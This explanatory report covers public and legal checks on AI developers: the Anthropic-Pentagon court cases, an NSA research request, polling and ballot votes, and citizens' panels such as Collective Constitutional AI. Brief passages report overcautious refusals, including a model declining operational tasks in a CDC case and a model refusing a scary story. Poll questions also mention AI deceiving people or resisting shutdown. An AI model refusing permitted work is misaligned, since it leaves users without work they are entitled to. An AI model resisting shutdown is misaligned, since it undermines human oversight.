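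Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial activity with it, even work unrelated to defence. The formal designation followed on 3 March. The next day Emil Michael, the official who had called Anthropic an unacceptable threat in a memorandum, emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

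The Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. If so, the dispute was mainly about who could rule out those uses.

### What the Pentagon's own rule requires

The Pentagon issued its policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, in 2012 and revised it in 2023. The directive requires that weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not ban autonomous weapons, which it defines as weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator.

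The word "appropriate" can be read in many ways. Suppose a commander orders a drone to attack any tank it finds in a particular valley during the next hour. Nobody approves the individual strike, so there is no human in the loop, and if the drone loses its radio link, there is no human on the loop either. The order could still satisfy the directive, because the commander used judgment in choosing the place, the time and the kind of target.

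The directive's other requirements are more specific. Weapons must go through realistic testing, and commanders must follow the laws of war. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development begins and again before troops receive them. Some defensive systems are exempt, such as those that shoot down incoming missiles under an operator's supervision, and the deputy secretary can waive the review when the military need is urgent.

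These safeguards are sensible, but they are the department's policy, and it can rewrite them without a vote in Congress. A supplier that accepts "all lawful uses" therefore can't rely on the directive to limit what its model will do in five years.

### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, so Anthropic had to challenge him in two courts. Lin ruled on 27 August 2026. The federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) ruled on 25 September in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

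| | San Francisco, August | Washington, September |
|---|---|---|
| **Law** | Section 3252, on military systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| **Whose interference counts as a risk** | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| **Did Anthropic pose such a risk?** | No | Yes, by two votes to one |
| **Did the government punish Anthropic for its views?** | Yes | No |
| **Was its chance to respond fair?** | No, it should have come first | Yes, even though it came afterwards |
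| **Effect** | Blocks the first designation, the agencies' ban and the contractor boycott | Leaves the second designation in force |

The difference in wording explains part of the split. The older law is about adversaries, and Lin found nothing to suggest that Anthropic was one. The 2018 law covers the risk that any person may "sabotage", "maliciously introduce unwanted function" or "otherwise manipulate" a product to disrupt it or deny its use. The majority in Washington decided that manipulation does not require a bad motive and depends on "what Anthropic does, not why", as quoted in CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by a trade group that supported Anthropic in court.

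Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the words around "manipulate" limited it to subversive acts carried out by deception. Her reading seems better, because a supplier that writes a restriction into a contract isn't hiding it. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly argues that the majority relied on a dictionary even though Congress's own words described different threats. The majority's best point is that Congress wrote "any person" in 2018 when it could have written "an adversary" again.

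The judges also disagreed about the facts. Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and that the Pentagon's own testers examine every new version first. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority in Washington replied that Anthropic shapes each new version through training, and that the department cannot use systems that "remain trapped in amber". That worry is reasonable but applies to every supplier. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May. The government had conceded in San Francisco that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any comparable model.

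The two courts' findings on free speech are the hardest to reconcile. Lin relied on the public attacks by Trump and Hegseth, on Michael's email, and on a justification that officials wrote only after Hegseth had announced the result. The appeals court held that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term. Both motives could have been present. But the refused term explains why the Pentagon would stop buying Claude much better than it explains why the Pentagon would bar a company that makes army boots from using Claude for its accounts.

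Anthropic's expected losses were also out of proportion to the contract. The government did not rebut Anthropic's evidence that all the measures together would cut the company's 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, at least ten times the value of the whole contract.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November. That day Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree, because it had reversed three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018. Meanwhile, the narrower label still excludes Claude from the Pentagon's systems.

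### Should a supplier be able to refuse?

The government's case starts from legitimacy, because Americans elect a president to command the armed forces and did not elect Amodei. The majority in Washington wrote that "it is the President and the Secretary of War who must" balance the risks of a new technology (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). If one company can rule out surveillance, another could refuse to help defend an ally because its owner has factories in the attacking country. Many people who admire Anthropic's refusal would dislike Elon Musk's in 2022, when he declined a Ukrainian request to switch on his Starlink satellite service near Crimea for an attack on Russian ships.

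Armed forces also need to know that their equipment will work. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier keeping control over lawful military uses of a product that operations depend on. Michael told the court that Anthropic had offered an exception under which the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time before crossing one of the two limits. If that is accurate, it was a bad proposal, because a commander under attack should not have to wait for a company to answer a call.

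Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's fear of overly constrained models "shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation. Anthropic had no way to enforce the two contractual limits, so they could not have caused such a shutdown. Claude's training could, because a model may refuse a task that resembles something it has learned to avoid. A similar problem occurred in 2025 at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix it. Testing before an operation protects better against such refusals than a promise of unlimited use.

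The supplier can argue that declining to sell something is different from vetoing a policy. Pfizer stopped supplying its drugs for executions in 2016. Elected legislatures had authorised the executions, but states could still look for drugs elsewhere. The Pentagon also had other suppliers, as Hegseth said, and OpenAI announced a deal with it within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. A supplier may also know things that the buyer doesn't, such as how often its model mistakes one kind of vehicle for another.

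Anthropic's argument is strongest where the law sets few limits. American agencies can buy location records from data brokers that they would normally need a warrant to demand from a phone company. For years a shortage of staff limited what they could do with such records. If an analyst needed ten minutes to study one person's movements, studying 300 million people would take 25,000 analysts a year. An AI system could do the same work with hardly any staff, and this could be lawful because Congress never expected it to be possible. Permission for "all lawful uses" would then include uses that Congress hasn't yet considered.

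This doesn't mean that companies should fill the gap permanently. Anthropic's two limits protect the public only as long as Anthropic keeps them, and it dropped its promise to pause unilaterally in the same month that it refused Hegseth. The limits also bind only Anthropic. Amodei dismissed the safeguards in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater", and he may be right, but he runs a competing company.

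In the fairest arrangement, the government would decide what its forces may do, a company could decline to take part, and the government would then buy from someone else without trying to ruin the company that refused. Lin's ruling comes close to this, since she accepted that the Pentagon may choose its own suppliers. Under the appeals court's reading, as Henderson warned, the next supplier must agree to the secretary's demands or risk the same label. Congress could settle the underlying question by deciding when a machine may kill without a person's approval and how much data about Americans the government may buy. A secretary would then have to follow those rules whatever the supplier's contract allowed.

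### The NSA's request

The US government has also tried to restrain developers in private. In early December 2026 the New York Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the government, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. The agency also asked them to confine any further work to a small team that coordinated with it, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). Both companies had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet, but said these posed no immediate threat.

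VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the administration asked for a pause, but that it is unclear whether every company agreed. Intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work. On 8 December, the NSA disputed reports that it had asked for a pause, according to Barrett (2026) in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*.

VandeHei also writes that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. This could matter more than one request. He compares it to "a secret regulatory regime" and approves of it. At least one intervention became public. According to headlines in TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'*, Anthropic blocked access to two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, under US government orders, and Fable 5 later returned after what the company called "a misunderstanding".

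There is a good case for keeping some of this quiet. If a company finds a way to break the codes that protect bank transfers, publishing the details would let thieves use it before banks could change their systems. The NSA probably also understands the danger better than any other part of government. A request that slows research for a few months while banks catch up could be what the public would want.

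But the public can't judge that if it doesn't know the power exists. A request has no legal force, so a company can refuse it, but one that has watched Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon may not feel free to. There is also no obvious way to appeal a request that was never officially made. An agency that can hold back a model because it threatens national security could also hold one back because it embarrasses the president, and outsiders couldn't tell which reason applied.

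The government can keep a weakness secret and still be open about its review process. US intelligence agencies already publish yearly counts of some kinds of surveillance order without naming the targets. The government could likewise publish how many models it had reviewed, how many it had held back and under what law, and let a congressional committee see the rest.

### Which powers held

| Case | Who could stop it | Did they try? | Did it hold? |
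|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's leadership, 2023 | OpenAI's nonprofit board | Yes | For five days |
| OpenAI's plan to end nonprofit control | Attorneys general of Delaware and California | Yes, by setting terms | Yes, the nonprofit kept control |
| Anthropic's training, if safeguards fell behind | Anthropic | It dropped the promise to pause alone | No |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI | Yes | Yes, though a successor followed within two months |
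| The two military uses of Claude | Anthropic, by refusing | Yes | For Claude, but the Pentagon had other suppliers |
| The measures against Anthropic | Two federal courts | One did | The wider bans fell and one label remains |
| Cryptography research | The NSA, by asking | Reportedly; the NSA disputes it | Unclear |

The outcomes of these cases depended on whether the developer could get around the constraint, as well as on legal authority. OpenAI's board had ample authority but lost because the people it was restraining could rebuild the company elsewhere. The attorneys general had narrower power but controlled something OpenAI needed, much as California's Department of Motor Vehicles controlled Waymo's permits. A regulator whose approval was required for each frontier model would be in a similar position, provided the developer could not move the model to another country.

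Seven cases are too few to support much more than that, and, like the scandals over automated systems, they are only the ones that became public. Most involve OpenAI and Anthropic, which publish more about their disputes than many rivals do. Google, Meta and xAI may have had fewer such conflicts or kept them private.

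## What polls and votes show about the limits the public wants

Attorneys general, judges and defence officials have tried to restrain AI developers on the public's behalf. Pollsters have asked people what limits they want, and in November 2026 voters in ten American states decided some limits themselves.

### How worried people are

From 24 to 28 September 2026, the polling centre AP-NORC interviewed 2,140 American adults. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly in the United States, 8% thought it was developing too slowly, and about a quarter thought the pace was right. Seventy-six percent of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said "too quickly".

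Other pollsters got similar answers. In February, 63% of Americans told Pew Research Center (2026) that AI was advancing too quickly, even though another 16% said they weren't sure. In May, 71% told YouGov (2026) the same.

The share of Americans who felt more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026). It was still 52% in June 2026, after three years of rapid AI progress.

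Answers about human extinction vary much more. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Only 41% were concerned when YouGov asked about any technology, although the broader question should have drawn at least as many worried people. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports that when the online magazine The Argument asked 3,008 registered voters whether extinction was likely, 27% said it was.

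| Poll | What people responded to | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Concern that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival | 73% |
| YouGov | Concern that a technology will cause the end of the human race | 41% |
| The Argument | Whether AI is likely to make humanity extinct | 27% |

The pollsters asked at different times, but wording probably explains much of the gap. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% could reasonably be concerned about it and still call it unlikely.

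Jain also found that only 6% of voters named AI as one of their two top issues, and politicians can safely ignore a large majority whose votes depend on something else. According to the headline of Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), 71% of Americans said they preferred candidates who support stricter AI guardrails, but a voter may prefer such a candidate and still choose another because of food prices.

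### How the options change the answer

In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (November 2026), Our World in Data compared five surveys and found more negative than positive views of AI in all of them. The size of the gap is less reliable because it depends partly on whether people can give a mixed answer, as shown by comparing the Quinnipiac results with those in Pew Research Center's *Americans predict AI’s impact on society, them will be more negative* (2026) and Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI*.

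| Survey | Subject | Negative | Positive | Both or mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Harm or good in daily life | 53% | 34% | None reported |
| Pew Research Center | Effect on society over 20 years | 40% | 16% | 31% |
| Ipsos | Effect on society today | 35% | 10% | A majority |

The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) provides the clearest evidence on how wording affects poll answers. The institute, an advocacy group, surveyed 1,007 likely voters online on 10 and 11 June and presented the same policy alongside different alternatives.

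| Policy | Alternative | Chose the policy | Chose the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary ban on AI more powerful than today's | No regulation | 63% | 17% |
| Temporary ban on AI more powerful than today's | Mandatory safety standards | 21% | 66% |
| Ban on local data centres | Data centres with no AI rules | 57% | 21% |
| Ban on local data centres | Data centres with AI guardrails | 38% | 47% |

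A newspaper could truthfully report that either 63% or 21% of voters prefer a ban, depending on which question it cited. The survey's margin of error of 4.2 percentage points covers only chance differences in who answered. Fox News warns readers of its own polls that question wording and order can also influence results. The institute used volunteers from online panels, who may differ from other voters, but that would not explain why the same people changed their answers. Most respondents seem to want strict rules, and would accept a ban if the only alternative were no rules.

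### Whether anyone should build superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against uncontrolled AI development, published a survey of 2,000 American adults in October 2025. The pollster Bryson Gillette's report, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), describes superhuman AI as far exceeding the best human performance at almost every mental task. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports that 30% thought nobody should ever develop it, and 34% would allow it only after confirmation that people could control it and make it safe. Only 16% were content for companies to develop it through normal business or as fast as possible.

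Among respondents, 64% opposed building superhuman AI under current conditions, but fewer than half of those opponents wanted a permanent ban. Before answering, respondents read that supporters expected enormous benefits and critics warned of extreme risks, which seems a fair summary. They also read that many researchers thought AI could go from expert to superhuman level within months or even weeks, which may have made some respondents more cautious.

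Support for a pause also depends on which other options a poll offers. Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a proposal in Congress to pause advanced AI until a new regulator had set rules, and to ban superintelligence. More than two-thirds agreed with it, Common Dreams reports. When the Quinnipiac University Poll offered four options, only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found in September that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

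### What people would give up

Regulation in general is easy to support because everyone can imagine the rule they would like. In October, 66% of Americans wanted more regulation of AI and 12% wanted less, according to Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A University of Southern California survey also found a majority for more regulation (Millman, *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI*, 2026).

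Priorities are also easy to endorse when people don't have to choose between them, as in the AP-NORC poll. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that about eight in ten people in the poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Nearly as many said the same about protecting workers, and about half said it about promoting innovation.

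Some pollsters do mention a tradeoff. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. But most Americans already think AI is moving too fast, so for them a slowdown is a benefit. A harder question would set safety standards against something people want. In Bryson Gillette's survey, 83% thought curing diseases was a good reason to develop AI as capable as human experts. A pollster could ask whether people would still support safety standards that delayed a cancer drug by two years.

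Support can fall sharply when a poll question includes a cost in dollars. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* describes a Politico poll in which 37% supported a new data centre in their area. Support fell to 23% if the centre added $5 a month to their energy bill and to 12% if it added $50. The question was about a data centre, not a safety rule, but a rule that raised people's bills might lose support in the same way.

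People seem more certain that they want a human to oversee decisions about them. Fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision without human supervision on matters such as hiring, loans or parole, according to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*. But human reviewers sometimes make an accurate AI's decisions worse, and people might answer differently if pollsters told them how many extra mistakes the supervision would cause.

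### Forty-one votes on data centres

On 3 November 2026, American voters decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres in ten states, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Voters went against data centres in 40 of the 41 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*); the exception was Harwood, North Dakota. They approved bans, temporary halts to development and other restrictions (Williams, 2026, *Voters Reject Data Centers In 40 Of 41 Ballot Measures*).

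Voters rejected data centres for mostly local reasons. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) lists electricity costs, land use and local control, and *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) describes anger over utility costs and pollution. Tax breaks were another grievance in Texas, where an exemption for data centres is projected to cost the state $3.3 billion. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) quotes a Texas organiser who says rural voters noticed that officials who claimed to have no money while closing schools were "also giving billions to data centers".

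The 40-to-1 result makes the public look more united than it is. In a national survey of 1,330 citizens in February and March, the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 49% opposed a new data centre in their area, 21% supported one and 30% were neutral. If every town held those views and the neutral residents did not vote, data centres would lose every vote by 70% to 30%, even though only about half of residents opposed them. Opponents may also have pushed for votes mainly in places where they expected to win.

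These votes are a weak guide to what people think about the safety of AI models. Someone who fears superintelligence and someone who uses a chatbot all day could both vote against a data centre to protect their water supply. Neither could use that ballot to ask for better safety tests or an independent auditor. Residents can also want data centres in their country but not near them.

Views about AI itself probably explain some of the support for local bans on data centres. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, support for a ban fell by 19 points when the data centre came with AI guardrails. But those guardrails included help for workers to retrain as well as safety rules, so the survey can't show which of them reduced support.

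Unlike polls, the votes still constrain developers. A company needs somewhere to put the computers that train a frontier model, although if one town turns it away, it can try the next town or another country. A statewide ban would be harder to avoid, and Ruddock notes that Gina Hinojosa, who won the Texas governorship the same day, had called for a halt until the legislature could pass restrictions. However, such limits slow carefully tested models as much as recklessly developed ones.

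### Do voters know enough?

Many people admit they know little about AI. In March 2026, 34% of adults told the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) that they knew "just some" about it and 19% "hardly anything". Just under half the people in Bryson Gillette's survey correctly judged whether AI can deceive humans. Critics of public control can argue that such voters have no sound basis for deciding which models are dangerous or where to set a computing threshold. Voters could delay lifesaving treatments by setting it too low or get a false sense of safety by setting it too high.

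One reply is that experts have misjudged AI too. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts and found that almost everyone had expected too little progress. This is a good reason to question experts, but not to ignore them in favor of voters, because AI experts did better than the public, which was among the groups that missed by the most.

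Voters don't need to set technical thresholds for AI. Few could assess a drug trial, but they can insist on an independent assessment before a company sells the drug, and they can vote out a government that abandons the tests. Voters choose the aims and their representatives, and specialists work out the thresholds. Estlund argued that expertise alone doesn't give anyone authority over other people.

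Many people seem to want this division of labour. Navigator Research found that Americans most trusted independent experts, outside both government and the industry, to regulate AI. People in Bryson Gillette's survey preferred scientific organisations and government regulators over AI companies to decide how to develop advanced AI. Someone would still have to appoint those experts and be able to dismiss them.

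Elected representatives may be the weakest part of democratic control over AI. Labow reports that 39% of respondents in the AP-NORC poll said they could trust neither party to do a good job on AI. A voter who wants stricter rules may find no candidate who offers them, or may have to accept a candidate's views on taxes and immigration to get them.

### What polls cannot settle

A poll cannot show whether a popular rule would work. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 86% agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed "off switch", but the question included no details of how one would work, and researchers still treat reliable shutdown as an unsolved problem. A popular rule can also be unfair. A majority could support an AI system that wrongly denied benefits to a small minority, and courts might rightly stop it.

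American polls also leave out most of the people American models affect. Ipsos's *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, a survey in 32 countries, found that people in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI, while people in Europe and North America were more nervous. A limit that most Americans wanted might therefore be unpopular in countries where people hope to gain more from AI.

It is also hard to predict what people would want if they knew more. In Bryson Gillette's survey, 79% of those who scored highest on a test of AI's current abilities thought possible extinction was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48% of those who scored lowest. But the test included questions about whether AI can deceive people or resist shutdown, so people who had read about the dangers were likely to score well. People who worked in AI were unusually supportive of unrestricted development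 (52%), perhaps because they understood AI better or because their jobs depended on it. Giving ordinary citizens evidence and time to discuss it would test more directly whether knowledge changes their views.

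## Trials in which citizens deliberate on rules for AI

Since 2022, governments and AI companies have tried citizens' panels to help set rules for technology, along with cheaper methods that involve no discussion.

### From a lottery to recommendations

Organisers usually choose a panel through two lotteries. Suppose a government wants 60 members. It writes to 10,000 randomly chosen households, and 400 people volunteer. If 30% of adults have a degree but 60% of the volunteers do, the organisers randomly draw 18 members from the graduates and 42 from everyone else. They can balance age, sex and region in the same way, but the panel may still differ from the public in ways they haven't measured. For example, people who will give up three weekends to discuss AI are probably more interested in it than their neighbours are.

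Members normally receive a fee, so that fewer people have to decline for lack of money. They read a briefing and question speakers who disagree, such as a developer and a trade unionist. They then talk in small groups, each with a facilitator who keeps the loudest person from taking over. The groups draft proposals, the full panel amends them, and those that win a large majority go to whoever set up the panel. The organisers can steer the result by choosing the question. If they ask only how a welfare agency should use AI, the panel may never discuss whether the agency should use it at all.

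Claudia Chwalisz, who runs the democracy organisation DemNext, told the podcast Denizen that panel members don't have to seek re-election or pay for a campaign. That frees them from lobbyists, but it also means that voters can't remove them, so a panel is a poor replacement for a parliament. It is a better alternative to an open consultation, which mostly attracts people who already care about the issue. *Democratising AI* (2023) argues that recommendations have a stronger claim to legitimacy when a representative panel makes the final choice.

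### Panels that governments have run

Belgium's government brought together 60 randomly selected people for three weekends in early 2024 to discuss what they wanted from AI in Europe. EU governments had already approved the text of the AI Act on 2 February, so the panel could influence only what came later.

*FARI participe à la quatrième Assemblée citoyenne pour le climat de Bruxelles* (Hannaert, 2026) describes plans for a more recent panel, in which about 65 Brussels residents will meet in autumn 2026 to advise the regional government on making digital technology sustainable, fair and accessible. At EU level, about 150 people finished a panel on democratic resilience in November that covered technology among other subjects and made 23 recommendations, according to *Citizens' panel delivers 23 recommendations on democratic resilience* (AiSeek, 2026). The European Commission says the recommendations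 will inform its work, which commits it to very little.

In March 2024 Taiwan's digital ministry sent text messages to 200,000 random phone numbers and chose 447 of the people who replied. They met online in groups of about ten to discuss fraudulent advertisements, many of which used AI to imitate celebrities. Large majorities wanted platforms to verify their advertisers and to share victims' losses if they didn't. In July, after the panel had met, parliament passed an anti-fraud law that imposed similar duties. The law might have passed without the panel, because scams had already angered many voters.

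### A constitution written by 1,000 Americans

Taiwan's assembly was one of several "alignment assemblies" promoted by the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that experiments with public input on technology. The nonprofit's *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI* announced another, in which members of the public would write the rules for training a model.

Anthropic's training method, constitutional AI, uses a written list of principles, or constitution. An AI judges which of two answers better fits a principle, and training makes the model more likely to produce answers like the better one. Anthropic's staff normally choose the principles. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) explain how they turned the public's suggestions into principles instead, a process in which the organisers' choices mattered at almost every step.

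A survey company recruited 1,002 American adults who roughly matched the population in age, gender, income and region. The organisers admitted only people who had both read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because pilots without this filter had attracted more junk responses. This excluded people who had no interest in AI, although AI may affect them just as much.

Participants used Polis, an online tool on which people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The organisers supplied the first 21 statements and think these made little difference. But at least nine of the 21 reached the final constitution, alone or merged with participants' statements, and five of those nine drew on Anthropic's existing principles. Participants voted for them, so the organisers may have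 correctly guessed what participants would support.

Moderators then cut the list to 275 statements by removing duplicates, nonsense, abuse and anything they considered irrelevant. They removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because the chatbot could not report anything. Many AI agents can now send emails, so today the statement would raise a serious question that moderators should leave to the public.

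Next, software compared people's votes and sorted them into two groups with different opinions, one nearly twice as large as the other. Each statement's score was the share of the first group that agreed with it multiplied by the share of the second:

score = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B)

If 90% of the larger group and 85% of the smaller one agree, the score is about 0.77. If 95% and 60% agree, it is only 0.57, even though about 83% of all participants support the statement. The organisers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 separate ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution. This put the cut-off at 0.723, so a statement with equal support in both groups needed just over 85% in each.

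*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls the process a kind of majority rule. That is only partly fair, since the smaller group could block something the larger one wanted. But the formula protects only groups that the software detects. If disabled people made up a tenth of each group and all opposed a statement that everyone else supported, the statement would still score 0.81 and pass.

The high threshold for agreement also excluded the most contested questions. One statement put the common good before individual rights, another put individual liberty before collective welfare, and neither passed. The model will still get questions where these values conflict, and its answers will depend on the rest of its training. Huang and colleagues see the broad agreement on other statements as a sign of common ground, but *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) argues that the industry's search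 for one model to suit everyone rests on "an illusion of consensus". The selection method can't show which view is right, because it kept only statements that people agreed on.

Finally, the organisers merged similar statements and rewrote them as instructions. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful." The constitution had 75 principles and shared about half its concepts with Anthropic's, but it emphasised objectivity and the needs of people with disabilities more.

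### What the public's principles changed

The researchers trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, so the constitutions probably caused any differences between them.

| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Language and general knowledge | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Social bias | Lower in all nine categories | Higher |
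| Helpfulness rating | 6 | 8 |
| Harmlessness rating | 0 | 22 |

The last two rows use Elo, a rating system from chess. A gap of 22 points means raters would prefer Anthropic's version about 53% of the time, a barely statistically significant difference. Public input therefore reduced the model's bias with little or no loss of ability. The bias test checks whether a model relies on stereotypes when it has too little information, so a model trained to be objective may do better partly because it guesses less.

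When someone asked whether the moon landing was faked, the publicly trained model explained why it wasn't, while the other model declined to take a view. But the publicly trained model refused to write a scary story about death, apparently because one principle was "Choose the response that is least scary." If participants had discussed that principle, someone would probably have objected that people enjoy scary stories. They only voted and added statements, so the trial was closer to an elaborate poll than to a citizens' panel.

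The tests also didn't directly measure whether either model followed its constitution. *C3AI* (2025) noted that researchers had not yet studied how closely such models follow specific principles.

The organisers had told participants they would "play a part in the decision-making processes at a leading AI lab". In 2024 Anthropic added one principle from the trial, on disability, to the constitution it used for Claude. But the Yale political theorist Hélène Landemore points out that a small internal team wrote Claude's new constitution in January 2026, with input from the model and a few outside experts but none from the public. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, she asks Anthropic to open the next revision to the people it will affect.

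### OpenAI and Meta consult the public

In 2023 OpenAI funded ten teams, from nearly 1,000 applicants, to design ways for the public to influence AI. Landemore advised the programme and says it fell far short of what OpenAI's reach could support. For *How Democratic is Open AI's Democratic Inputs Program?* (2024), Moats and Ganguly interviewed some of the teams. They criticise assumptions the teams shared, including that participation must work at huge scale and produce abstract principles on which people agree. An abstract principle would have been of little use to the Dutch parents whom officials wrongly accused of fraud, who needed the government to change one repayment rule.

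Two years later, OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to rank four possible responses to each of 5 to 20 sensitive prompts (*Collective alignment*, 2025). An AI ranked the same responses according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. People agreed with the AI about 80% of the time. As OpenAI acknowledges, this figure may overstate their agreement with the rules, because the company had already trained that AI on data about human preferences.

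Where people disagreed with the AI, OpenAI drafted changes and its internal reviewers decided which to adopt. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that the company clarified that models may write political content for a broad audience. OpenAI refused to allow more political content tailored to particular people, although participants supported it, and postponed a decision on erotica for adults.

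OpenAI had a good reason for the refusal. A letter that tries to persuade one voter looks harmless to someone judging a single answer, but ten million such letters could distort an election. A panel could have weighed that danger if OpenAI had explained it and given people time to discuss it. OpenAI also didn't ask participants whether its final wording reflected their views. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that mechanisms like this one "help keep humanity in control of how AI is used", which is a large claim for a survey the company can overrule.

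Meta's community forums came closer to real deliberation. Meta ran the first in 2022 with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, and Landemore reports that nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries discussed harassment in virtual reality in small online groups. Forums on generative AI followed in 2023 and 2024, each with more than 1,000 people. In the 2023 forum, majorities in all four participating countries accepted chatbots that act like humans, provided users know they are talking to an AI. Meta chose the topics and was not bound by the advice.

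### Letting an AI write the group's statement

Large groups can't easily write a text together, so researchers at Google DeepMind built an AI mediator that drafts statements for small groups. They named it the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. In Tessler and colleagues' *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), each participant wrote an opinion, and the model drafted statements meant to win the whole group's approval. Participants criticised the leading draft, and the model revised it. The British groups discussed topics such as Brexit, immigration and the minimum wage.

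The experiments involved 5,734 people. Participants tended to prefer the AI's statements to those of human mediators and rated them clearer and less biased. But the human mediators were ordinary participants, so this doesn't show that the AI would outperform a professional mediator. Tessler and colleagues also found that groups were less divided after AI mediation, but not after simply sharing opinions.

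A statement can also win approval by being vague. Almost anyone could endorse "Immigration should be fair and well managed," but an official couldn't act on it. *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, argues that AI should support the human side of deliberation. People who argue face to face may learn to trust one another, which they can't do by sending comments to a machine.

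Using such a mediator to write rules for AI companies would create a conflict of interest, since one of those companies would probably have built it. Landemore cites an investigation by The Economist that found the values of leading models are often more extreme than those of the average person in 88 countries. A panel could reduce the risk by using models from several developers and letting its members rewrite the result.

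### Himmelreich's case against participation

Himmelreich (2022), in *Against "Democratizing AI"*, raises five objections to having the public take part in more decisions about AI. He thinks the demand for participation rests on weak grounds, because it doesn't answer a real need to make AI legitimate. He also argues that participation duplicates existing institutions, takes time and money that some people don't have, can lead to immoral choices, and is the wrong remedy for the injustices that prompt calls for it. He would prefer to make the agencies that already govern AI more democratic.

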